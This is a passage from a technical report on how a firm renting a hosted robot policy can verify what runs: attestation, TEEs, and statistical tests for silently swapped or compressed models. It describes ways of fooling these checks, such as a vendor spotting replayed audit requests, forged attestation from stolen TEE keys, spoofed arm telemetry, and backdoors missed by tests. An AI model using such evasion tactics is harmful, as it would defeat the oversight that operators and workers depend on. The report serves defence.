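The nonce prevents an attacker from reusing an old response. Without it, as Banks and colleagues explain, an attacker could request an attestation from a healthy device, save the response, infect the device, and return the saved response to the next person who asks. With a nonce, step 4 would fail because the saved response contains the wrong one.

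Engineers have built many versions of this exchange. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for them, called the RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS) architecture. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published it as an informational document, not a standard.

| Role in RATS | Job | In the packing example |
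|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The vendor's server |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | The checking program |
| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | The planner and the packing stations |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the known-good hashes | A test laboratory, an auditor or the vendor |

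The firm also writes two sets of rules, one for what evidence the verifier should accept and one for what the stations should do with the result. Birkholz and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a quality of the machine and trust as a choice by whoever relies on it. The firm might accept a server with slightly old firmware for stacking foam blocks but refuse it for handling knives.

A station can get the verifier's result in two ways. In the background-check model, each station passes the server's evidence to the verifier and waits for an answer. In the passport model, the server gets a result from the verifier and then shows it to every station. The passport model suits 20 stations that use the same server, but each result needs a short expiry time.

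### Measured boot and the TPM

A program that hashed itself could report any hash, so in measured boot each program hashes the next one before starting it. A small program in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the bootloader hashes the core of the operating system, and the operating system can hash the program that serves the policy. No earlier program checks the first one, so the firm has to trust what the manufacturer says about it.

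Many computers store these measurements in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own keys. The chip doesn't go looking for software to measure. Other components send it hashes, and it combines each one with the value already in a register:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so a malicious program that starts late can't erase the record of what started before it. Loading the same two components in reverse order gives a different result. When a challenge arrives, the TPM signs the register's value together with the nonce.

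This method is awkward to use because it covers everything on the machine. An ordinary server loads hundreds of components, and one routine update changes the final value. The verifier then needs a log of the individual hashes and a reference value for each.

### TEEs on processors and GPUs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) reduces the amount of software the renter has to check. It is a hardware-protected area of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's operator and can attest to what it runs. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, for example, protect a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) from the company that owns the physical machine. The processor measures the virtual machine as it starts and signs the result.

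The policy's five billion parameters, at two bytes each, fill a ten-gigabyte weights file. A server usually loads a file that large after starting up, so the first measurement would miss it. The measured program must therefore either contain the expected hash of the weights and refuse any other file, or add the hash of whatever file it loads to the evidence.

A policy does most of its calculations on a graphics processor (GPU), outside the main processor's protection. NVIDIA has built trusted execution environments into its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. The protected virtual machine requests an attestation from the GPU, checks it, and sets up an encrypted link before sending the weights. The renter needs evidence about both chips, because a genuine processor could be passing images to an unprotected GPU.

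Cai and colleagues measured the overhead on one NVIDIA H100 GPU running Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters.

| Measurement | Requests at once | Without TEE | With TEE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | +9% |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | +16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | −15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | −3% |

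An extra 11 milliseconds would matter little to a policy like π0.7, which can handle a lag of 240 milliseconds. But a robot sends images from several cameras with every request, and the system must encrypt them on their way to the GPU. The packing firm should ask for timings on its own requests, including the slowest ones, because a single late chunk can stop an arm.

### Tying the evidence to the connection

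A dishonest vendor could pass attestation with genuine evidence by running the agreed policy on one server and forwarding every challenge to it, while a cheaper model on another machine controls the robots.

To prevent this, the server creates the key pair for its encrypted connection inside the TEE and includes a hash of the public key in the evidence:

s = Sign(k, m, n, H(connection public key))

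The station then confirms that the server at the other end of its connection holds that key. If the measured software never releases the private key, only that software can read the station's images or send replies that the station will accept. The station doesn't have to repeat the attestation for every chunk, because it can attest when it connects and rely on the encrypted connection after that.

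This arrangement is harder to apply to large services that route requests through a gateway, as Physical Intelligence does for its hosted models. If the gateway decrypts requests and forwards them to whichever server is free, the station has a secure connection to the gateway but no evidence about the server. A vendor could let the encrypted traffic pass through unopened, or run the gateway in a TEE too and have it attest every server behind it. Alternatively, the policy server could sign each reply together with a hash of the request, which would also protect the 50 actions from a tampered gateway.

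### Giving an unfamiliar hash a meaning

The packing firm has never seen the policy's weights, so it can't learn anything from their hash alone. The hash is 64 random-looking characters whether or not the vendor was careful. The vendor can publish a reference value for comparison, but a match shows only that the server is running the policy the vendor specified.

The firm can link the hash to tested behavior by requiring attestation during its own acceptance test. If the policy completes 299 trials without a failure, and every reply comes from a server that attests to the same hash, the firm can store that hash as its reference value. The test result then applies to any server that later attests to the same hash, within the conditions the firm tested.

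A test laboratory can do this for a renter without the staff or the equipment. The full arrangement needs five steps:

1. The vendor starts the firm's fine-tuned policy in a TEE. The laboratory demands attestation and records the measurement m.
2. The laboratory runs 299 trials with the firm's goods and sees no failures.
3. It signs a report that gives m, the task, the range of conditions, the number of trials and failures, and an expiry date.
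4. The vendor starts the same software for the packing hall. Each station's checking program sends a fresh nonce and receives the server's evidence.
5. The program compares the hash in the evidence with the hash in the report. It also checks both signatures, the nonce, the connection key and the expiry date.

If any check fails, the planner refuses to issue commands and sends the order to a person. Because the planner is a language model and might misread an error or follow a misleading note in an order, the station's client should also enforce this rule in ordinary code by discarding actions from any server that has not passed. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar use of attestation in power grids and chemical plants, where equipment accepts commands only from devices that have proved their state.

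The laboratory has to demand attestation itself in step 1. If it copies a hash from the vendor's email instead, the vendor could give it one policy to test and the hash of another. A common file format would help different verifiers read such reports. The draft *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2024) specifies one for reference values and endorsements of hardware, but the firm would still need a way to attach the test results.

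### What the hash has to cover

The measurement must include everything that can change the robot's movements. For π0.7, this means the weights, the serving program, the code that processes camera images and the number of passes that refine each chunk of actions. If the number of passes is in an unmeasured settings file, the vendor can reduce it without changing the hash.

Someone also has to know what the measured program does, because a server could run a program whose hash never changes but which downloads new weights every week. Cai and colleagues conclude that users need open-source serving software as well as a way to check the hashes of the weights. With open code, the firm or its auditor can build the program, confirm that the hash matches, and read the code to check that it loads only the named weights. The vendor can still keep the weights secret. If the vendor won't publish the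 serving code, an auditor could read it under a confidentiality agreement and sign the reference value instead.

Under strict matching, if the vendor repairs a security flaw in its serving program, the measurement changes, every station rejects the server, and the hall stops shipping its 12,000 orders a day. The firm could ask for separate hashes of the weights, the code and the settings, and require a full acceptance test only when the weights change. A code change would still need at least a short test, because new code can also alter behaviour.

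All 20 stations together could run 299 trials in 45 minutes, but trials spread over several days would give better evidence. So the firm should ask the vendor to keep the old version running until the new one has passed.

A matching hash also carries over every weakness of the test, including any backdoor whose trigger the laboratory never used.

### When the robot attests to the vendor

When a sealed policy runs on the renter's robot, the robot often has to attest to the policy's provider, rather than the provider to the renter. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wants to keep customers from examining a machine learning model in the devices they buy. The device stores the model encrypted. When it starts, its trusted execution environment attests to the manufacturer's server, which releases the decryption key only if the measurement is acceptable.

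In this arrangement, the robot is the attester and the vendor is the relying party. Only the vendor learns that the robot is running approved software. The same hardware could also answer a challenge from the renter, so before signing, the packing firm should ask for the right to send one. It could then compare the sealed policy's measurement at each station with the one in the laboratory's report.

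The vendor may also be able to update software inside the TEE remotely. RATS also covers this case, in which a management server checks a device's TEE and installs, updates or removes programs until it meets the current rules. This makes repairs convenient, but it also means a policy inside the renter's own building can change overnight. Each station should attest to the renter again after any update and before its arms move.

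The firm also depends on the vendor's key server. If the stations need a new key at every restart, a power cut in the packing hall during an outage at the vendor would leave all 20 idle. A key that stays valid for several days would prevent this, but the vendor would then have to wait longer to shut out a robot that someone had tampered with.

### Attesting the robot's own computers

An honest policy server can't make up for a compromised robot. A packing station has a computer that runs the client, a controller for each arm, and smaller processors in the cameras and grippers. RATS calls this a composite device. One component collects evidence from the others and passes it on with a description of how they fit together.

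The firm can easily check 20 stations one at a time, but an operator with thousands of robots may want a protocol that combines the results. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) compares 40 such protocols. Some return a single yes or no for the whole group, while others list the state of each device. A packing firm would need the list, because with only a yes or no, one bad gripper could stop work in the whole hall without anyone knowing which to replace.

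Most of the 40 protocols measure the program stored in each device, so they miss an attack that leaves the program intact but makes it run its instructions in the wrong order. Suppose a controller checks whether a gate is closed and then either moves the arm or stops it. An attacker who exploits a memory error might make the controller jump straight to the movement. The hash is still correct because the stored instructions haven't changed.

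Control-flow attestation records the path a program takes. At each branch, engineers add a small call that writes the destination to protected memory. The verifier compares this log with a map of the program's legitimate jumps, so it would detect that the controller had reached the movement without passing the check. Ahmadi and colleagues found only one collective protocol that does this.

In *TRACES* (2024), Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues built a version for an ordinary microcontroller, a small processor like those in sensors and motors. They tested it on eight short programs, most of which read sensors or ran standard calculations. The time from the verifier's request to the arrival of the final report rose by between 12.5 and 268 milliseconds. Sending the logs accounted for most of the increase. The longest log, about 12,900 bytes, takes more than a tenth of a second to send over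 the prototype's serial cable.

A packing arm needs a new target every 20 milliseconds, so a pause of 268 milliseconds would make it miss 13 targets. While the program runs, TRACES also switches off interrupts, which processors use to respond to urgent events such as someone pressing a stop button. After each report, the device waits for the verifier's approval before continuing. Caulfield and colleagues suggest letting the program run until the next report is due, but a compromised device would then have longer to do harm. On current evidence, the method is better suited to checks between orders than to checks during a movement.

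### Proofs of execution under deadlines

A proof of execution links an output to the code that produced it. The device signs the code's hash, the output and the verifier's challenge together, and it can do so only if that code ran. A camera could use this to show that an image came from its capture routine and not from malware elsewhere on the chip.

Earlier designs required the routine to run without interruption, which a robot with several urgent tasks can't allow. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) presents PEARTS, a system that lets other tasks interrupt the routine while a protected monitor logs when they do and for how long. The monitor also records any attempt to touch the routine's memory or devices. The verifier can then reject an output that arrived too late or followed interference.

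PEARTS ran on a microcontroller alongside FreeRTOS, a common operating system for devices that must meet deadlines. Programs took 10.6 to 19.8 per cent longer with one task, and 11.6 to 26.8 per cent longer when eight other tasks shared the processor. The logs were 84 to 244 bytes.

A robot can tolerate this slowdown only if it has enough time to spare. If a motor routine must finish within one millisecond, a 20 per cent increase is harmless when the routine normally takes 0.5 milliseconds, since it then takes 0.6, but a routine that normally takes 0.9 would take 1.08 and miss its deadline. An engineer would have to measure the slowest case on the actual controller.

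Both prototypes ran on chips far too small for a VLA, so they could protect a camera or a gripper but not the policy. PEARTS doesn't protect against a bug in the routine whose execution it proves, which is why Joia Neto and colleagues suggest combining it with control-flow attestation. Perhaps few robots on sale have either system. In *DB-PAISA*, Bagayatkar, Kim and Tsudik (2024) write that manufacturers of small connected devices largely ignore such proposals because they have no compelling reason to add security features.

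### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A vendor could also prove its calculations with mathematics, without a protected chip. It first publishes a commitment c, which fixes the weights w without revealing them. For each request x it returns an output y and a proof that

y = f(w, x), where c is the commitment to w

The renter can check a cryptographic proof of which policy ran much faster than it could run the policy itself. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights. The renter doesn't have to trust a chip maker, and physical access to the server doesn't help a dishonest vendor forge a proof.

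Proofs take too long to produce. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported proofs for language models with up to 13 billion parameters, more than twice the size of π0.7. Each proof took just under 15 minutes, but a packing station needs a new chunk of actions every half second. Even a system 100 times faster would take about nine seconds, so the arms would have to move before the proof arrived.

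The firm could still use proofs for spot checks. At 40 requests a second for ten hours, the hall sends 1.44 million requests a day. If a proof for the policy also took 15 minutes, one machine running around the clock could complete 96 a day, or one for every 15,000 requests. The vendor would sign all its replies, and the firm would then choose 96 at random to be proved. A vendor that used a cheaper model for 5 per cent of requests would have a 99 per cent chance of being caught within a day. At 1 per cent of requests, the chance would be 62 per cent.

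Such a check detects cheating after the arms have moved, so it deters cost-cutting better than it prevents injury. Policies that refine a chunk from random noise give different outputs for the same picture, so the proof must also cover how the vendor chose the noise. These proofs usually require a version of the model that uses whole numbers, so the firm would have to run its acceptance test on that version.

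### Changes after measurement

A hash describes software at the moment of measurement. An attacker may change the program after the device measures it and before the device runs it, a gap that security engineers call time of check to time of use. A nonce shows that the signature is new, but the signed measurement may date from the last restart, so the gap remains.

The protected system therefore has to prevent changes to the program after measuring it. TRACES makes the program's memory read-only until the run ends. A TEE on a server keeps the operator out of the virtual machine's memory, but a flaw in the serving program could still let an attacker in through an ordinary request. Frequent restarts from a measured copy limit how long the attacker can stay. If the firm restarted and attested the server once an hour, an attacker could affect up to 144,000 of the hall's requests before losing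 access.

### Physical attacks and the chip maker

Banks and colleagues point out that most attestation protocols assume nobody tampers with the hardware. This is a large assumption for a hosted policy, because a vendor that owns its servers can physically open them at any time.

Researchers showed in 2025 that such an attacker can succeed. *WireTap* extracted the key that signs attestation evidence from an Intel server processor. *TEE.fail*, published later that year, did the same on newer Intel machines and used the stolen keys to defeat the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs. Someone with such a key can sign evidence for software that isn't running, and steps 4 and 5 of the exchange would accept it. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope for their TEEs.

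These attacks require physical access to the machine, so attestation still works against an intruder who breaks in over the network. It is weakest against the vendor's own staff, who can reach the machine. The packing firm could ask the vendor to run the policy in a large cloud company's data centre, where the vendor has no physical access. The vendor would then need help from someone at the cloud company to cheat. The evidence should show that the server is in that data centre, since a key stolen from any machine of the same type might otherwise be accepted.

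The renter also has to trust the chip maker. Cai and colleagues describe TEEs as shifting trust from the provider's honesty to the hardware manufacturer's integrity. The manufacturer could certify a false key, or a government could order it to. More often, someone will find a flaw and the manufacturer will fix it with new firmware. The checking program should therefore reject old firmware versions and check the manufacturer's list of withdrawn keys. If the server has an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, the renter has to trust both companies.

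### Authentic but false sensor data

A robot can send correctly signed messages that misrepresent what it is doing. Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Seeing is Not Believing* on a physical Franka arm running ROS 2. Their malicious software changed the arm's commands and reported joint positions before they reached SROS 2, which then authenticated and encrypted the false data as usual.

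The arm carried out unauthorised movements while the operator's screen showed it picking and placing normally. The attack succeeded in all 200 trials, 100 with SROS 2 and 100 without it. It needed only one compromised add-on on the robot's computer, with no administrator rights or stolen keys. About 10 per cent of the 74.7 million downloads of ready-made ROS software packages that the researchers counted came from outside the main verified publishers.

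Statistical checks on the joint readings didn't help much. Shen and colleagues ran the attack 100 times against each of four detectors:

| What the detector checked | Attacks that got past it |
|---|---|
| Whether readings stayed within normal limits | 98% |
| Whether reported speed matched the change in position | 100% |
| Whether the joints trembled together as on a real arm | 95% |
| Whether readings followed the timing patterns of real hardware | 87% |

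The researchers also forged camera images, but only still pictures of the finished task. They considered it impractical to fake several live video streams at once, and they assumed that no independent sensor was watching the arm. The packing firm can take advantage of both limits by mounting a separate camera above each table, connected to a computer that runs none of the robot's software.

The attack left the official ROS 2 files unchanged, so measuring only those files would miss it. Measuring every program and add-on that the station loads could reveal an unfamiliar one, unless the malicious add-on was already present when the firm recorded its reference values. Shen and colleagues recommend signing each reading inside the sensor, with a counter that prevents anyone from replaying old ones. Software on the robot's computer could then no longer forge the data, but a signed image can still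 mislead the policy if someone tapes a photograph in front of the lens.

### Asking a vendor for attestation

Cai and colleagues name provider adoption as the main barrier to attestation, since a renter can't add it to somebody else's server. Neither an encrypted connection nor a model name in a reply proves which policy is running. The packing firm should treat any hosted policy as unattested until the vendor sends evidence that the firm's own program can check.

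A vendor that offers attestation should be able to say which chips sign the evidence, what the measurement covers, who can read the serving code, and where the encrypted connection ends. The firm can then test the answers, for example by asking the vendor to start a server with one harmless setting changed and seeing whether the stations refuse it. If they keep packing, either the measurement doesn't cover the setting or the client isn't enforcing the result.

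## Detecting a changed policy from its outputs

Attestation is the stronger check, but if the vendor doesn't offer it, the packing firm can only use the replies to tell which policy is running. Even an unchanged policy can answer the same picture in different ways, so the firm has to compare many replies from March and April statistically, rather than one from each month. Researchers have built such tests for language models, but apparently not for renters of robot policies.

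### Kinds of change

Physical Intelligence advertises rapid updates and plans to keep giving customers its newest models. An announced update is the easiest change to handle because the customer knows when to retest. In a silent update, the vendor changes the model or its settings but keeps offering it under the same name.

A vendor may also switch to a cheaper substitute, such as an older release or a simplified copy. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026) describes two robot models simplified to produce a chunk of actions in one pass of the action network instead of four or five.

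A compressed version is the same policy with its weights rounded to fewer bits (quantization). Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 would shrink the policy's weights file from ten gigabytes to 2.5. *VLAQuantBench* (2026) reports tests of compressed policies on a physical Franka arm, with 50 runs per setting. The success rate stayed within six percentage points of the original with 8-bit weights and fell substantially with 3-bit weights. A six-point difference is three runs out of 50, which could be chance, but a real drop of that size would spoil 720 more orders a day in the packing hall.

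The vendor may make any of these changes for only some requests, even by accident. In August 2025, a routing error sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. A later change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made this worse. Some users had trouble while others saw normal performance, so their reports contradicted each other.

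Behaviour can also change while the weights stay the same. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three changes to a coding product that affected different groups of users without changing the underlying model. For robots, *Ground Your Steps* (2026) treats the schedule of refinement passes as a setting an engineer can adjust with the weights fixed, and each schedule gives a different distribution of action chunks.

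### How often hosted language models change

Silent changes seem to be common. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 language-model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly.

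Resellers can also substitute models. *KBF* (2026) compared 28 resellers' services with the models they claimed to offer, using questions at the edge of each model's factual knowledge. Seven gave answers inconsistent with the claimed model.

### Three audits for language models

Cai and colleagues asked language models to identify themselves. The answers often gave the correct model family, but almost never the correct size or whether someone had compressed the model. This method can't be used on a policy that returns only movements, because it has no text output.

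They also trained classifiers to distinguish a compressed model's text from the original's, but these were only 48 to 52 per cent accurate, no better than guessing. A third method, model equality testing, collects replies from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then measures how much the two sets differ. It could detect some complete substitutions of large models. But when the substitute supplied only 20 per cent of the replies, the test raised an alarm about 5 per cent of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

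Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the service:

1. The auditor sends an ordinary prompt to the service and keeps its reply.
2. A trusted copy of the model answers the same prompt 100 times.
3. The auditor scores all 101 replies by how unlikely their words are under the trusted copy, then notes where the service's reply ranks.
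4. After 100 prompts, the auditor checks whether the ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest, as they should if the models match.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the detection rate over every share of substituted replies from zero to 100 per cent. The average was between 39 and 64 per cent for 4-bit versions of three models, but only between 5 and 13 per cent for 8-bit versions.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, concentrated on providers that substitute a model for only a few requests. Their method gives each reply a score:

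z = (surprise of the reply − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The surprise of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability under the claimed model. An honest provider may use a different temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are, which shifts all the scores together. API-TAIL therefore finds the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall and counts the replies that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if the count is higher than an honest provider's settings normally produce.

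API-TAIL's false-alarm rate never exceeded 7 per cent on 26 apparently honest services. When a substitute model answered 10 per cent of 200 requests, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it detected the substitution at most 7 per cent of the time, even when the substitute answered a quarter of 400 requests. It also failed to flag services using 4-bit weights when the replies were short.

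| Method | Reference the auditor needs | What could reveal the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Replies from a trusted copy | Repeated or unusual prompts |
| Rank-based test | A trusted copy and its word probabilities | Little, since each prompt is ordinary and sent once |
| API-TAIL | The claimed model's weights | Little, for the same reason |

The renter of a closed robot policy has none of these references. Many robot policies also use flow matching, which turns random noise into an action step by step (*Flowing With Purpose*, 2026). *Gaussian Distillation* notes that such policies have no simple formula for the probability of an action, so even a renter with the weights couldn't easily compute the scores that the last two methods use. Model equality testing is easier to adapt because it needs only two sets of replies.

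### Using the service's own past as the reference

The firm only needs to know whether the model has changed since the acceptance test, not which model the vendor claims to run. It can therefore use replies recorded during that test in place of the trusted copy.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use past replies in this way. They look for prompts on which a language model is almost evenly split between two first words, because even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. They record 50 replies to each of five such prompts, then request three more replies to each prompt every day. In 23 days, they found lasting changes in eight of 53 services. In one case, the provider's public changelog showed that it had redirected requests for one model to a different one, but customers who didn't read the changelog would have seen only the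 old name.

A robot policy might have similar ties. If two identical mugs stand on the table and the arm reaches for each about half the time, a small update might make it reach for one more often. But the theory behind the method covers models that choose from a list of words, whereas a robot policy produces continuous movements.

### A replay test for the packing hall

A replay test sends old observations to the policy again and compares the new replies with the recorded ones. The arms don't move. The firm could run one in six steps:

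1. During the acceptance test, the client saves 100 complete requests, including the exact image files, joint readings and instructions. *QVLA* (2026) reports that compressed policies failed mostly when grasping, making contact or placing an object, so most of the requests should come from those moments.
2. The firm sends each request 20 times while the accepted version is running and stores the 2,000 chunks. It clears the policy's memory before each request.
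3. On a later night, it sends the same requests 20 times each. At one station's normal pace of two requests a second, this takes 17 minutes.
4. A program turns each chunk into a list of 700 numbers and scales them so that joints and grippers count equally.
5. For each observation, the program measures the difference between the old and new chunks, then averages the result over all 100.
6. It mixes the old and new chunks for each observation, splits them at random into two groups of 20, and calculates the average difference again. It does this 999 times. If the real difference is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, the policy may have changed.

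This is a two-sample test. A suitable measure for step 5 is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which *ActSafeGuard* (2026) uses to compare a policy's chunks with expert demonstrations. It starts with a similarity k between two chunks u and v:

k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical chunks and approaches zero as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. With a for old chunks and b for new ones,

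MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

If the policy hasn't changed, old and new chunks are about as similar to each other as to other chunks in their own group, so the result is close to zero.

Comparing averages would be simpler but could miss a change. Suppose the accepted policy grasps a mug from the left half the time and from the right otherwise. A substitute that always reaches for the middle would have the same average position, but the MMD between the two policies' outputs would be large.

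Averaging over many observations makes small changes detectable. Suppose the height of the gripper in one scene varies from reply to reply with a standard deviation of about 2 millimetres, and an update lowers it by 1 millimetre. With 20 old and 20 new replies, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.63 millimetres, so a 1-millimetre shift could easily be chance. Averaging the differences over 100 scenes with the same shift reduces the standard error to 0.063 millimetres, which makes the change obvious.

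No published study appears to have tested whether methods for detecting a changed language model also work for someone renting a robot policy. The closest robot research addresses the owner's problem. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) and *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) help an owner detect whether someone is reusing its policy, and both rely on a signal that the owner planted beforehand. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) measures statistical distances between a policy's successive action chunks to predict that policy's failures rather than to detect a different policy.

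A replay test also can't show how serious a change is. *Quantizing in the Loop* (2026) describes how a heavily compressed policy acts slightly differently, reaches a position it handles badly, and then strays further. Starting from the same scene and random noise, the original policy opened a drawer, while the 2-bit version reached for the drawer above and stalled. In a replay, the policy's movements don't affect the inputs it receives next, so a small difference in its outputs could still lead to many more dropped mugs in real use.

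### Why unchanged policies raise alarms

The 20 repeats allow for the random noise in each reply. If the vendor lets the firm choose the random seed, which fixes the noise, the firm can remove most of this variation and detect smaller changes with fewer requests.

Some variation remains even with fixed noise. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the batch size can change the order of its calculations and therefore the rounding. The next request may also go to a different type of GPU. When Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling in two language models and sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies, the outputs never matched exactly.

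The renter can cause a false alarm too. Zhu and colleagues found that one service omitted the space at the start of each reply, which made model equality testing report a difference every time. Restoring the space cut the detection rate to 21 per cent. In the packing hall, a new version of the client library might compress images differently or list the joints in another order. Before blaming the vendor, the firm should check its own software and how many actions the arms execute between observations. *VLAQuantBench* found that executing 50 actions instead of the intended 10 lowered success with the same policy.

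The shuffling in step 6 doesn't account for differences between one night's servers and the next. The firm can measure these by running the replay 19 times at different hours during the acceptance period. If nothing changes, the twentieth session has a 5 per cent chance of giving the highest score so far. An alarm at that level would go off falsely about 18 times in a year of nightly tests. Requiring two nights in a row above the earlier maximum would cut this to fewer than two a year, but would delay a genuine alarm by a day.

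### When only some requests go to a substitute

Partial substitution weakens the replay test. If P is the distribution of the accepted policy's chunks, Q the substitute's, and ρ the share of requests that go to the substitute, then

MMD(P, (1 − ρ)P + ρQ) = ρ × MMD(P, Q)

A share of 5 per cent produces a twentieth of the discrepancy that a complete switch would, and a four-hundredth of the squared discrepancy.

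The firm could instead examine individual replies. If the vendor sends a random 5 per cent of requests to a substitute, a random sample of 59 replies has a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of including at least one from the substitute. The same calculation gives the 59 clean trials in the acceptance test.

The firm must still recognise that reply as coming from a different policy. It might flag any reply that is unusually far from the 20 recorded chunks for the same scene. If this flagged 80 per cent of the substitute's replies, the firm would need 74 audits instead of 59 for the same chance of a correct flag. But if it also flagged 1 per cent of replies from the original policy, 59 audits of an honest vendor would produce at least one false flag 45 per cent of the time.

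Counting flags over a larger sample, as API-TAIL does, solves this problem. In 400 audits, an honest vendor would produce about four flags and the cheating vendor about 20. If the alarm were set at ten flags, an honest vendor would trigger it less than 1 per cent of the time and the cheating vendor about 99 per cent of the time. These figures depend on the invented rates of 80 and 1 per cent, which nobody has measured for a robot policy.

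The firm should also record which station sent each audit. One station accounts for 5 per cent of the hall's requests, so a vendor that sent all of that station's requests to a substitute would affect the same share. Comparing the stations would reveal the substitution much sooner than pooling their results.

### How a vendor could recognise the audit

A dishonest vendor that detects the audit can answer it with the accepted policy. Replay requests are easy to detect because they repeat the same image files, so the vendor could hash every image it receives and look for repeats.

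As with the acceptance test, the firm can hide the audit among an ordinary station's requests, sending each recorded observation only once. But the vendor received the same images during the acceptance test and may have kept their hashes to recognize them. Changing a few pixels would prevent a hash match, but not a search for similar images. Replay is therefore a good way to detect accidental changes and unannounced updates that the vendor isn't trying to hide, but a poor way to catch a vendor determined to cheat.

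Providers can also make an audit more expensive by changing the API's rules. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through the reseller OpenRouter, which blocked the single-token checks that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues relied on. A robot vendor could similarly limit repeated requests.

If the audit covers every order, the vendor can't give it special treatment. Suppose the accepted policy spoils one order in 200, or 60 a day across the hall. That number would usually vary by about eight from day to day by chance. If a change doubled the failure rate, the hall would spoil about 120 orders a day, and the firm would notice within a day. But new products or failing lamps can also raise the failure rate, and the firm learns of the problem only after the orders are spoiled.

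The firm can also track how smoothly the arms move, since a changed policy may succeed just as often as the original. *Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the jerk, or how abruptly acceleration changes, in a compressed policy's commands. Jerk fell by 6 to 16 per cent on three sets of simulated tasks, but almost doubled on another set, where the policy also succeeded less often. Movement that suddenly becomes smoother, as well as movement that becomes jerkier, may therefore be a sign of a different policy.

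### After an alarm or an update

Version pinning makes a change much easier to handle. The renter's requests name an exact version, and the vendor agrees to keep serving it. Many language-model providers offer this, but a renter can't tell from the name alone whether the version has changed, so it should continue its replay tests.

If an alarm goes off, the firm first repeats the test with the client version it used at acceptance. If the difference remains, it asks the vendor for an explanation and switches every station to the pinned version. A replay then shows whether the old behaviour has returned. If it hasn't, the firm should treat the policy as one it has never accepted and have people pack the orders until it has tested the policy again.

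An announced update follows the same path without the search for a cause:

1. All 20 stations stay on the old version.
2. The firm runs the full acceptance test on the new version, using orders that the vendor hasn't seen.
3. One station switches to the new version and receives the same mix of orders as the others.
4. If its results are at least as good as those of the other 19, they switch too.
5. The firm records a new replay set and asks the vendor to keep the old version available for a few more weeks.

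The third step limits the damage from anything the acceptance test missed. If the new version spoils one order in ten, a single station spoils 60 orders a day, while the whole hall would spoil 1,200. Smaller problems take longer to detect. If the old version spoils one order in 200 and the new one spoils one in 100, the station would spoil about six orders a day instead of three, a difference that could be chance. After ten days, it would have spoiled about 60 instead of 30, and the firm could be confident that the new version was worse.

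This procedure requires the vendor to run both versions for several weeks, so the firm needs a contract that guarantees notice of updates and continued access to the old version.

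## Limiting the robot's movements whatever the policy commands

A replay test can reveal a changed policy by the next morning, but before then an arm moving at one metre per second can hit a worker's hand. The packing firm therefore needs its own component, simple enough for engineers to check completely, between the policy and the motors.

### A simple component with the last word

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dropped from 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system calculated that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce runtime assurance. A complex controller, which may be a person or a neural network, normally runs the machine. A simpler mechanism checks each command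 against the machine's current state and changes or replaces any that would make the machine unsafe.

The mechanism uses no information about how the main controller works, so engineers don't have to verify the mechanism again when that controller changes. This suits a renter whose vendor may update the policy overnight. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting a learned controller's authority rather than proving the controller safe. Hobbs and colleagues warn that some confidence in the main controller is still necessary, so the firm still needs its acceptance test.

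### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which switches between two controllers. Each part needs a different amount of proof.

| Part | Job in the packing hall | What engineers must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced controller | The rented policy proposes actions | Nothing about its safety |
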